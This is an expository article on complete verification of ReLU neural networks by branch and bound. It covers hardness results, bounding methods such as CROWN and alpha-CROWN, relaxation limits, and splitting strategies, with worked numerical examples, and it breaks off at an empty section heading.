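# Branch-and-bound verification of ReLU networks, and how time limits shape comparisons between verifiers

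## The verification problem and what a complete verifier promises

Neural network verification uses algorithms to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region, rather than only on a finite set of test inputs. The region might be all images that differ from a given photograph by a barely visible amount, or all positions and speeds at which another aircraft is close and approaching. A program that attempts such proofs is a verifier. A verifier is complete if, given enough time and memory, it will either prove the property or find an input that violates it. In practice, users limit each run to some number of seconds or minutes, so published results, such as the share of test images on which a network is provably robust, include only what the verifier finished within that limit.

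Most work on complete verification concerns networks built from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. The leading tools handle these networks by branch and bound. They quickly compute a bound on the output and split the problem wherever the bound is too loose. The main example here is α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and whose command-line program is abcrown. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first in that year's run of the field's annual contest.

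### Networks and properties

A feed-forward ReLU network turns an input vector $x_0$ into an output vector by alternating two operations. Layer $i$ first takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and adds constants,

$$\hat{x}_i = W_i x_{i-1} + b_i,$$

and then applies the ReLU to each entry, $x_i = \max(\hat{x}_i, 0)$. The last layer, $L$, omits the ReLU, so the output is $\hat{x}_L$. Training chooses the matrices $W_i$ and vectors $b_i$; verification takes them as fixed. The scheme is less narrow than it looks. Convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are all linear, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out, and so is batch normalization once training is over.

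The standard example of a property is local robustness. A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Take an image $a$ with correct class $c$, and allow every pixel to change by at most $\varepsilon$. The network is locally robust at $a$ if every image in that box still gets class $c$. It is convenient to fold the scores into a single number, the margin

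$$f(x) = \text{score}_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} \text{score}_k(x),$$

which is positive exactly when class $c$ wins. Robustness at $a$ then means that $f(x) > 0$ everywhere in the box. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show that the same trick works for any combination, by AND and OR, of linear inequalities on the outputs: extra layers at the end of the network compute one scalar that must stay positive. Verification thus becomes a question about the sign of a minimum. The verifier need not find the minimum itself, only establish which side of zero it lies on.

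Some properties concern inputs other than images. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft. One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. The box ranges over physical quantities, but the mathematics is the same.

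### Stable and unstable neurons

A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so a neuron makes verification harder only if its input can be either positive or negative within the box. Suppose the verifier has shown that a neuron's input lies between $l$ and $u$ for every $x$ in the box. If $u \le 0$, the neuron always outputs zero, and Tjeng and colleagues call it stably inactive. If $l \ge 0$, it passes its input through unchanged and is stably active. Otherwise it is unstable. Loose bounds can cause a neuron to be classified as unstable even when its input never changes sign within the box, which is one reason verifiers try to tighten them.

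Once every neuron's on/off state is fixed, each layer is a linear map, so the whole network is a single linear function. The inputs that produce a given on/off pattern form a region with flat sides, so minimizing $f$ over that region is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve efficiently. With $n$ unstable neurons there are at most $2^n$ patterns, so a verifier could in principle work through them all.

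A toy network from Bunel and colleagues' 2020 paper is small enough to verify by hand. Its two inputs range over $[-2, 2]$. One hidden neuron receives $x_1 + x_2$ and the other receives $-(x_1 + x_2)$. The output is minus the sum of the two neurons' values, and the property is that the output stays above $-5$, so the margin is 5 minus that sum. Both neurons can receive anything from $-4$ to $4$, so both are unstable and there are four on/off patterns to check. With the first neuron on and the second off, the margin is $5 - (x_1 + x_2)$, which is lowest at $(2, 2)$, where it equals 1. The mirror-image pattern also has a minimum of 1, at $(-2, -2)$. The neurons can be both on or both off only where $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, and the margin there is 5. The minimum over all four patterns is therefore 1, and the property holds. If the inputs ranged only over $[0.5, 2]$, both neurons would be stable and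 the margin would be a single linear function.

For an ACAS Xu network with all 300 neurons unstable, the number of activation patterns is $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. Many of these patterns correspond to no input. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, cite a bound on the number of linear regions that grows as $w^{(\ell-1)d}$ for a network with $\ell$ layers, $w$ neurons per hidden layer and $d$ inputs. With six hidden layers of fifty neurons and five inputs, this bound is still around $10^{51}$.

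The size of the box matters as much as the size of the network, because a wider box tends to leave more neurons unstable. Katz and colleagues tested robustness around five points on one ACAS Xu network. At one of them, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for a radius of 0.1.

### What the hardness result implies

No method is likely to avoid exponential time on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as a large family of problems for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. Their proof translates 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of logical clauses with three literals each, into a network with one input per variable. For each clause, a ReLU computes

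$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which equals 1 if at least one of the literals $q_1, q_2, q_3$ is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Adding up the clause values gives the number of satisfied clauses. A fast verifier could decide whether that sum can reach its maximum, and so would solve 3-SAT fast.

The published proof had gaps, though its claim is correct. It used the violating input as the evidence to check, without showing that such an input always has a short description. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, since fixing the pattern leaves only a linear program to solve. They also repaired the step that forces real-valued inputs to behave like true and false, and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. With a fixed cap on the number of ReLUs, the problem takes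 only polynomial time, because the difficulty lies in choosing the pattern.

Later results suggest that this hardness is difficult to avoid. Froese and colleagues proved that, under a standard conjecture about 3-SAT, plain enumeration of linear regions is close to the best possible worst-case method. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) examines whether the hardness depends on weights that line up exactly, by letting an adversary pick a network and then adding small random noise to every weight and bias. It shows that, under another standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average over the noise for every network the adversary might pick.

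All of this concerns worst cases. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard, and experience with trained networks is mixed. Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on a digit classifier trained for robustness, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the median image needed no search because the first bounds settled it. In Katz and colleagues' experiments, splitting on about 10% of the neurons often fixed the state of all the others, but some instances in the same experiments ran out of time. NP-completeness is a good reason to expect some such instances, but we cannot use it to predict which ones will time out or how many a given benchmark will contain.

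### Soundness, completeness and the three outcomes

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if it settles every instance given enough time and memory. (Both definitions suppose exact arithmetic, and rounding errors in real programs can break soundness.)

Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. They replace the network with a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that contains all of its true behaviours and possibly some impossible ones. If the margin is positive throughout the relaxation, the property holds. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. In the toy network, a verifier that treats the two hidden neurons as independent allows both to output 4 at once, which no input can cause, so it proves only that the margin is at least $-3$. Running the same calculation for longer does not improve this bound. A complete verifier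 can split the problem into on/off cases and find the true minimum of 1.

In each run, the verifier therefore proves the property, refutes it with a counterexample, or leaves it undecided. Tools usually search for a violation, so they report "unsat" for a proved property (the search has no solution) and "sat" for a refuted one. Any other outcome, including a crash, counts as undecided. Memory limits, as well as time limits, can prevent a verifier from reaching an answer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard GPU implementations need the network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds to fit on a single device.

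Completeness thus guarantees an answer only when resources are unlimited, which they never are in practice. Tjeng and colleagues noted in 2017 that under a time limit a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of its queries. It still differs in that the user can raise the limit and expect to settle more. The first large experiment with Reluplex already shows the effect. Katz and colleagues proved one ACAS Xu property for 41 of the 45 networks, after roughly four and a half days of total computing time. The other four runs timed out, though those networks may well satisfy the property. The competition's rules make the limit part of the task by defining an instance as a network, a property and a timeout, so changing the timeout formally creates a different instance.

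### Finding counterexamples by attack

Refuting a property takes only one bad input, and the usual way to look for it is to follow the gradient. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts from a random point in the box and repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^t))\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that grows as the network's answer gets worse, $\eta$ is a step size, and $\Pi$ moves any point that has left the box back to the nearest point inside. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. If it finds a misclassified input, the instance is over. If it fails, the property may still be false. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images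 and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that gradient methods rarely miss something much worse. They conceded that isolated worse points could exist all the same. Their best digit classifier kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and that figure is an upper limit on its robust accuracy over the test set. A verifier supplies the lower limit. The images in between are the undecided ones.

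### From Reluplex to branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues trace the first verification method for neural networks to Zakrzewski, whose 2001 method handled networks with one hidden layer. Few methods scaled beyond toy networks until 2017, when Katz and colleagues published Reluplex. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a classic method for linear programs, by allowing ReLU constraints to be violated temporarily and repairing them one at a time. After repairing the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. Ehlers's tool Planet, from the same period, searches directly over on/off assignments and discards partial assignments that a relaxation shows to be impossible.

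Other groups handed the problem to commercial solvers for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimization with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with input $\hat{x}$ between $l$ and $u$, Tjeng and colleagues introduce a variable $z$ that must be 0 or 1 and require of the output $x$ that

$$x \ge 0, \quad x \ge \hat{x}, \quad x \le u z, \quad x \le \hat{x} - l(1 - z).$$

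Setting $z = 1$ forces $x = \hat{x}$, and setting $z = 0$ forces $x = 0$, so the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly. Stable neurons do not need $z$. This encoding, together with careful bounds, made it possible to verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, whereas Reluplex had handled 300.

These methods came from different communities and looked unrelated, but *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch and bound. Such a verifier has three components: a method for bounding the output on part of the problem, a rule for splitting a part whose bound is inconclusive, and an order for processing the remaining parts. Neither tool used the best option for every component. By recombining the components, Bunel and colleagues achieved a speed-up of almost two orders of magnitude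 over the previous state of the art.

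## How a verifier bounds a network's output

A bounding method computes a lower bound on the margin $f$ over a box of inputs. If the bound is positive, the property is proved on that box, but a negative bound does not settle whether the property holds. A bound is tight if it is close to the true minimum of $f$ over the box, and loose otherwise. Tighter bounds usually take longer to compute, and a single branch-and-bound run may need many thousands of bounds.

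The margin contains a maximum over the wrong classes, which verifiers avoid by taking one wrong class at a time. The correct class's score minus one wrong class's score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, so this difference can replace the network's last layer. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the CROWN method described below, points out that bounding the difference directly gives a better result than bounding the two scores separately and subtracting.

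The worked example from here on is the network

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

with both inputs between $-1$ and $1$. Each of its two hidden neurons can receive anything from $-2$ to $2$, so both are unstable. Call their outputs $p$ and $q$. Where both neurons are on, $p + q = 2x_1$, which is at most 2. Where only one is on, the sum is $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$, again at most 2. The true minimum of $f$ is therefore 0.5, which it reaches all along the edge $x_1 = 1$, and the property $f > 0$ is true.

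### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method pushes a range for every value forward through the network. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie between the vectors $l$ and $u$. A weighted sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight sits at its lower end and every input with a negative weight at its upper end, so the layer's values lie between

$$W^+ l + W^- u + b \quad\text{and}\quad W^+ u + W^- l + b,$$

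where $W^+$ keeps the positive entries of $W$ and $W^-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range by zero. All this takes about as much work as running the network a few times.

In the example, both $p$ and $q$ get the range $[0, 2]$, so the bound is $2.5 - 2 - 2 = -1.5$. This bound fails to prove the property because it allows $p = 2$ and $q = 2$ together, although $p = 2$ requires the input $(1, 1)$ and $q = 2$ requires $(1, -1)$.

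Intervals lose this information even where no ReLU is involved. Vorobyov and Ilyushin show this with the same two sums. Adding $x_1 + x_2$ to $x_1 - x_2$ gives $2x_1$, which lies in $[-2, 2]$, but interval arithmetic adds the two ranges and returns $[-4, 4]$. The error grows with depth. One of their schemes for spreading a network over two GPUs had to use intervals for some hidden neurons, and they compared its results with an ordinary CROWN run. On two-layer networks 256 neurons wide, the scheme substituted no intervals, and the final bounds agreed up to rounding. At the same width, the bounds differed by as much as 5.6 for four layers and 792 for six.

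### The triangle relaxation and the exact encoding

Over a range $[l, u]$ with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, the graph of the ReLU is a bent line from $(l, 0)$ through $(0, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. The smallest convex region that contains it is the triangle with those three corners. For a neuron with input $\hat{x}$ and output $x$, its sides are

$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge \hat{x}, \qquad x \le \frac{u(\hat{x} - l)}{u - l}.$$

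If every unstable neuron has to satisfy only these inequalities, minimizing $f$ becomes a linear program (LP). Because the LP is a relaxation, its minimum never exceeds the true minimum.

In the example, $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, and the upper side is $\hat{x}/2 + 1$. Hence

$$p + q \le \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 = x_1 + 2 \le 3,$$

and the bound on $f$ is $-0.5$. That improves on $-1.5$ but still proves nothing. At the input $(1, 0)$, for instance, both neurons receive 1 and really output 1, while the triangle lets each of them output 1.5. (On the two-neuron example of the previous section, the slopes of the two upper sides cancel and the triangle gives the exact minimum, so that network would leave nothing for a search to do.)

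The triangle's height at $\hat{x} = 0$ is $-ul/(u - l)$, so halving both $l$ and $u$ halves the height. Once the range no longer crosses zero, the triangle collapses to a line and the neuron causes no error. Much of the work of bounding a network therefore goes into tightening the ranges of its hidden neurons.

Relaxing the exact MILP encoding of the previous section gives the same triangle. That encoding shares the triangle's two lower sides but caps the output at both $uz$ and $\hat{x} - l(1 - z)$, where $z$ is a binary variable, either 0 or 1. With two such variables, a MILP solver would find the example's true minimum of 0.5. However, solvers usually begin by letting $z$ take any value between 0 and 1. The cap $uz$ then rises with $z$, while the cap $\hat{x} - l(1 - z)$ falls, since $l$ is negative. The output is therefore largest where the two caps meet, at $z = (\hat{x} - l)/(u - l)$.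 Its value there is $u(\hat{x} - l)/(u - l)$, which is the upper side of the triangle. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) proves this equivalence in full and describes it as folklore. A MILP solver thus starts from the triangle bound and closes the remaining gap by searching over the binary variables.

Two exact encodings can have different relaxations. Bunel and colleagues compare the version above with an older one that replaces both $u$ and $-l$ with the single constant $M = \max(-l, u)$. For a neuron with range $[-1, 3]$ and input 0, the relaxed version of the older encoding allows outputs up to 1.5, while the triangle allows outputs up to 0.75.

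### The CROWN backward pass

Solving an LP for every bound is slow. CROWN keeps just one lower and one upper line for each neuron, so it can compute a bound by substitution alone. The upper line is the upper side of the triangle. The lower line is $\alpha\hat{x}$ for some slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Any such slope gives a valid lower bound, because $\alpha\hat{x}$ is at most $\hat{x}$ when $\hat{x}$ is positive and at most 0 when $\hat{x}$ is negative. DeepPoly, another widely used method, performs essentially the same analysis.

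The pass starts at the output and works back to the input. At each stage it holds an inequality of the form

$$f(x) \ge v^\top x_i + d,$$

where $x_i$ contains the outputs of layer $i$. At the last hidden layer this is an equality, and $v$ holds the final weights. The next step is to remove the ReLUs of layer $i$. The right-hand side must never rise above $f$, so the sign of each neuron's coefficient $v_j$ decides which line takes the place of its output:

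- If $v_j$ is positive, a smaller output makes the right-hand side smaller. The pass uses the lower line, which the true output never falls below.
- If $v_j$ is negative, a larger output makes the right-hand side smaller. The pass uses the upper line, which the true output never exceeds.

The wrong line would give a number that may not be a valid bound. Stable neurons need no choice of line because they are already linear.

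The right-hand side is now linear in $\hat{x}_i$, the inputs to the ReLUs. Substituting $\hat{x}_i = W_i x_{i-1} + b_i$, which is exact, turns it into an expression in the outputs of layer $i-1$, with a new $v$ and a new $d$. Repeating both steps layer by layer ends with a linear function of the network's input. Its minimum over the box needs no solver, because each input coordinate appears in a term of its own. A coordinate with a positive coefficient goes to its lower end and one with a negative coefficient to its upper end. For a box of radius $\varepsilon$ around an image $a$, the resulting bound is

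$$v^\top a + d - \varepsilon \sum_k |v_k|.$$

In the example both neurons have coefficient $-1$, so both take their upper lines:

$$f \ge 2.5 - \left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1\right) - \left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1\right) = 0.5 - x_1.$$

The two $x_2$ terms cancel. Interval arithmetic cannot cancel them because it has already discarded their link to the inputs. The minimum is $-0.5$, at $x_1 = 1$, the same as the LP's. This is the example's root bound, the bound before any splitting.

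Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, run the real network on the minimizing corner to see whether it violates the property. In the example it does not, since $f = 0.5$ wherever $x_1 = 1$. They considered taking the test point from an LP solver, which would be more precise, but these solvers mostly run on CPUs and cannot keep up with a GPU that handles thousands of subproblems at once.

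The ranges $[l, u]$ have needed no extra work so far, but in a deeper network the verifier has to compute them, usually by treating each hidden neuron as if it were the output and running the same backward pass from there. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compare the amount of computation in one pass to that of computing a gradient. The total is much larger because the passes have to start from every layer. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, Zhang and colleagues put the total at order $m^2 n^3$, because a pass from all $n$ neurons of layer $k$ takes about $k$ products of $n \times n$ matrices, and $k$ runs up to $m$. A verifier can avoid most of this computation by using interval ranges for the hidden neurons, but this makes the triangles larger.

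An earlier method, Fast-Lin, chose $\alpha$ to make the lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN instead chooses $\alpha$ to minimize the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is $\alpha l^2/2 + (1 - \alpha)u^2/2$. The best slope is therefore 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and 0 otherwise. On a seven-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Zhang and colleagues proved an average radius 26% larger with this rule than with Fast-Lin, in less than twice the time.

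### Optimizing the slopes with α-CROWN

The area rule looks at each neuron in isolation, and what is best for one neuron need not be best for the output. Take $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5x$ on $[-1, 1]$. This function equals $|x|/2$, so its true minimum is 0. The ReLU has a positive coefficient, so the pass uses the lower line and gets

$$f(x) \ge (\alpha - 0.5)\,x,$$

which has the minimum $-|\alpha - 0.5|$. With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$ the bound is $-0.5$, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it is exactly 0. The area rule cannot find this slope, because $l^2 = u^2$ here and every $\alpha$ gives the same area.

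Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, made each slope a variable. If $L(x, \alpha)$ is the linear function at the end of the backward pass, the bound they look for is

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \; \min_{x} \; L(x, \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ now stands for the slopes of all the unstable neurons and $x$ ranges over the box. The inner minimum has the closed form given above. For the outer maximum, α-CROWN uses gradient ascent. It runs the backward pass, differentiates the resulting bound with respect to every slope, takes a step uphill, and moves any slope that has left $[0, 1]$ back to the nearest end. In the one-neuron example, a start at $\alpha = 1$ gives a derivative of $-1$, which pushes the slope down towards 0.5.

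The bound is sound even if the ascent stops short of the best slopes, because every $\alpha$ in $[0, 1]$ gives a valid bound. The verifier can therefore stop after any step and keep the best bound so far. Running more steps takes longer but can tighten the bound.

If the ranges $[l, u]$ stay fixed, the best slopes give exactly the triangle LP's bound. α-CROWN can still give a tighter bound than that LP, because it computes the later layers' ranges with backward passes that have their own slopes, and adjusting those slopes can shrink the triangles. An LP has to take the ranges as constants, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. In one run that Xu and colleagues plot, α-CROWN's bound starts well below the LP's and soon rises above it. When they rebuilt the LP with the improved ranges, the LP's bound was again slightly better.

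None of this helps for the two-neuron network. Both coefficients are negative, so the calculation doesn't use the lower lines, and the ranges $[-2, 2]$ are already exact. The bound stays at $-0.5$ whatever the slopes.

### Cost against tightness

| Method | Two-neuron network (true minimum 0.5) | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5x$ (true minimum 0) | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $-1.5$ | $-0.5$ | One forward sweep |
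| CROWN, slopes 0 or 1 | $-0.5$ | $-0.5$ | Backward passes from every layer |
| α-CROWN | $-0.5$ | $0$ | The same passes, repeated at each gradient step |
| Triangle LP | $-0.5$ | $0$ | A linear program |
| MILP | $0.5$ | $0$ | Exponential in the worst case |

The exact method becomes expensive on quite small networks. Liao and colleagues gave a full MILP encoding of a digit classifier with 500 ReLUs up to 10,000 seconds per image, and the average run took 6,100. (They go on to use binary variables for only a few neurons, a compromise that a later section takes up.)

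Within branch and bound, a fast bound can be more useful than a tight one. Xu and colleagues compared their verifier, which uses α-CROWN, with BaBSR, which solves an LP for each subproblem. Both verifiers used BaBSR's heuristic for choosing neurons. On the easiest properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, where neither ran out of time, BaBSR averaged 585 branches and 522 seconds, while the α-CROWN verifier averaged 2,589 branches and 12 seconds. BaBSR therefore took about 0.9 seconds per branch, and the α-CROWN verifier took less than 5 milliseconds. Much of the difference comes from hardware, since the GPU bounded hundreds of subproblems together but did not speed up the LPs. However, α-CROWN is well suited to a GPU because its backward pass consists of matrix products.

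Computing bounds can also take a lot of memory. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's largest test, a network with about 4 GB of weights in its hidden layer needed nearly 27 GB at the peak of a CROWN run. They found that the stored slopes took up more memory than the weights once the search began.

Until recently, practical implementations of α-CROWN existed only in Python. The most widely used is auto_LiRPA, the library that computes the bounds for α,β-CROWN. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents a C++ implementation called Luna and compares it with auto_LiRPA on 11 benchmark sets from VNN-COMP 2025, using 20 gradient steps and the same learning rate for both. On CPUs with a 300-second limit, Luna returned bounds for 1,974 of 2,004 instances and auto_LiRPA for 1,887. Most of the difference came from one set of image classifiers, where Luna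 finished 170 of 200 instances and auto_LiRPA 100. On a GPU, both finished every instance, and Luna was roughly two to three times faster. These counts include every instance for which a tool returned bounds in time, whether or not the bounds proved anything.

Some of Luna's speed-up over auto_LiRPA has little to do with bounding. On a set of small sentence classifiers, auto_LiRPA averaged 5.1 seconds per instance on ordinary processors, while Luna averaged 0.5. Auto_LiRPA also took about 5 seconds on several other sets of easy instances, which suggests a fixed start-up delay. Such a delay makes up most of the running time on an easy instance but hardly matters on one that takes minutes.

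The two tools also returned different bounds. In the runs on ordinary processors, Luna's bounds were on average tighter on five sets, equal on four and very slightly looser on two. The largest gap was on a set of approximated controllers, where Luna's output ranges were about 10% narrower. LeCates and Wu attribute such differences to choices that the published algorithm leaves open. For example, each gradient step is chosen only to improve the output bound, so it may widen the range of some hidden neuron, which can make more neurons unstable and loosen later bounds. To prevent this, Luna always uses the tightest range found so far. Two tools can therefore run α-CROWN for the same number of steps and return different bounds.

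### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Better slopes cannot raise the lower bound for the two-neuron network above $-0.5$, and other networks have similar limits. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) placed Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and several other methods in one framework and showed that none of them can beat an LP that gives every neuron its tightest possible relaxation, which for a ReLU is the triangle. The same limit applies to methods that work with the dual problem, the usual way to bound a minimum from below. It also applies to α-CROWN, which beats only LPs built on looser ranges.

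Salman and colleagues then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the LPs exactly and measure how far existing methods fell below this limit. The exact LPs proved a radius only slightly larger than the one proved by a method that needs much less computation. The smallest adversarial perturbation that PGD found was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the LP radius. A weak attack would also produce such a gap, but the LP also proved considerably fewer images robust than exact MILP did, so most of the shortfall seems to come from the relaxation.

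A verifier can get past the limit by considering the neuron's inputs. The triangle treats $\hat{x}$ as a single number with a range, although it is a weighted sum of several values, each with its own range. Tjeng and colleagues had already noted that their encoding is no longer the tightest possible in that case. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, derived the tightest relaxation of a single neuron over a box of such values. For the two-neuron network, one of its inequalities is easy to check by hand. Since $x_1$ is at most 1, the first neuron's input never exceeds $1 + x_2$, which is never negative, so $p \le 1 + x_2$. Similarly, $q \le 1 - x_2$. Adding the two inequalities gives $p + q \le 2$ and hence $f \ge 0.5$, the true minimum.

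The number of these inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed how to find the inequality that a given point violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs, so a verifier can add inequalities only as needed. In their experiments, even a fast propagation method based on these inequalities verified more images than the triangle LP did.

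Other methods constrain several neurons jointly. In the example, $p + q \le 2$ is such a constraint, and the two triangles together do not imply it. These multi-neuron relaxations are tighter but considerably slower. As a compromise, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes computing joint constraints for only a few neurons, chosen with the heuristics that verifiers otherwise use to decide where to split.

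*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that joint constraints are also incomplete for general ReLU networks, even if they describe each layer as tightly as a convex relaxation can or extend over any fixed number of layers. Rewriting the network into a suitable equivalent form can make them exact, but it cannot do this for single-neuron relaxations. For a network as trained, however, such bounds on the whole box cannot prove some true properties, so a complete verifier has to split the problem.

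## How the search splits the problem

If a verifier's first bound is negative, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part, because a bound over part of a problem is usually tighter than a bound over the whole. The subproblems form a tree. The original problem is the root, and each subproblem that the verifier splits has two children.

### The loop

Bunel and colleagues give the algorithm in a general form that finds the exact minimum of $f$. A simpler version is enough to decide whether $f > 0$:

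```
open = {the whole problem}
while open is not empty:
    if the time limit has passed: return "undecided"
    take a subproblem P out of open
    compute a lower bound on f over P
    if the bound is positive: continue     (P needs no more work)
    run the network on a test input x
    if f(x) <= 0: return "refuted", x
    split P into two parts and add both to open
return "proved"
```

The test input can be any point in the original box, because a violation anywhere in the box refutes the property. Verifiers usually take the minimizing point described in the previous section. The search ends as soon as a test input violates the property, but a proof requires the list to be empty.

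### Splitting on a neuron

Neuron splitting picks an unstable neuron and creates a subproblem for each of its two states. The "off" subproblem constrains the neuron's input to be at most zero, and the "on" subproblem constrains it to be at least zero. Neither subproblem needs a relaxation for that neuron.

Take the two-neuron network of the previous section, whose root bound is $-0.5$, and split on the neuron that receives $x_1 + x_2$. On the off side $p = 0$ and $q$ keeps its upper line, so

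$$f \ge 2.5 - \left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1\right) = 1.5 - \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2}.$$

The minimum is 0.5, at $(1, -1)$, which settles this side. On the on side $p = x_1 + x_2$, and

$$f \ge 2.5 - (x_1 + x_2) - \left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1\right) = 1.5 - 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2.$$

The minimum is $-0.5$, at $(1, 1)$, no better than at the root. The real network gives 0.5 at that point, so the point is not a counterexample, and the verifier splits the on side again, using the other neuron. The margin is $2.5 - (x_1 + x_2)$ with that neuron off and $2.5 - 2x_1$ with it on. Both have a minimum of 0.5 over the box. The proof takes five nodes: the root, its two children, and the two children of the on side.

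The search always ends because each split fixes one more unstable neuron. With $n$ unstable neurons, a path has at most $n$ splits and the tree has at most $2^{n+1} - 1$ nodes. Once a path has fixed all $n$ neurons, $f$ is linear on the subproblem, and a linear program finds its exact minimum there. This final step must enforce the constraints added by the splits. A backward pass that minimizes over the whole box ignores them, and may return a negative number for an on/off pattern that no input produces.

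Splitting guarantees an answer only if it eventually removes the relaxation. This can fail for global robustness, a property that compares two runs of a network on nearby inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits on whether a neuron's input is larger in the first run or the second. After this split, the difference between the neuron's two outputs can still be anything from zero to the full difference between its two inputs. The relaxation never becomes exact, so the search is incomplete even with unlimited time.

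### Splitting on an input

Input splitting divides the input box, usually by halving one side. Each half is an ordinary verification problem on a smaller box, and the verifier recomputes the neurons' ranges for that box.

Suppose the verifier halves $x_1$ in the example. On the left half, where $x_1 \le 0$, both neurons receive values between $-2$ and $1$, so the upper line is $(\hat{x} + 2)/3$ and

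$$f \ge 2.5 - \frac{2x_1 + 4}{3} \ge 1.17.$$

On the right half the range is $[-1, 2]$ and the upper line is $2(\hat{x} + 1)/3$, so

$$f \ge 2.5 - \frac{4(x_1 + 1)}{3} \ge -0.17.$$

Halving $x_1$ again on the right half gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.1, so this proof also takes five nodes. Halving $x_2$ at the root would have been worse, because both halves would have a bound of $-0.17$ and remain unproved.

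Input splitting needs a different argument for termination. Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) note in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* that the relaxation is exact on any sub-box where every ReLU is stable. However, some sub-boxes never become stable. In the example, $x_1 + x_2$ changes sign along a diagonal, and some pieces lie across that diagonal however finely the verifier cuts the box. But as the pieces shrink, the neurons' ranges and the triangles shrink too, so the bound on a small enough piece is arbitrarily close to the true minimum there. If the minimum of $f$ over the box is positive, the search will therefore end in a proof, provided that it neglects no dimension or piece. If the minimum is negative, the search will eventually test a point where $f$ is negative.

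The remaining case is a minimum of exactly zero, which the example has if its constant is 2 instead of 2.5. The property to prove is then only that $f \ge 0$, which is true. Neuron splitting proves this with the same five nodes, and the bound at each of the three leaves is exactly 0. Input splitting never finishes, because the piece containing the corner $(1, 1)$ has a negative bound at every size. Bunel and colleagues' general algorithm avoids such endless runs by stopping when its upper and lower bounds on the minimum are within a set tolerance, so it locates the minimum only to within that tolerance.

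### Few inputs or many

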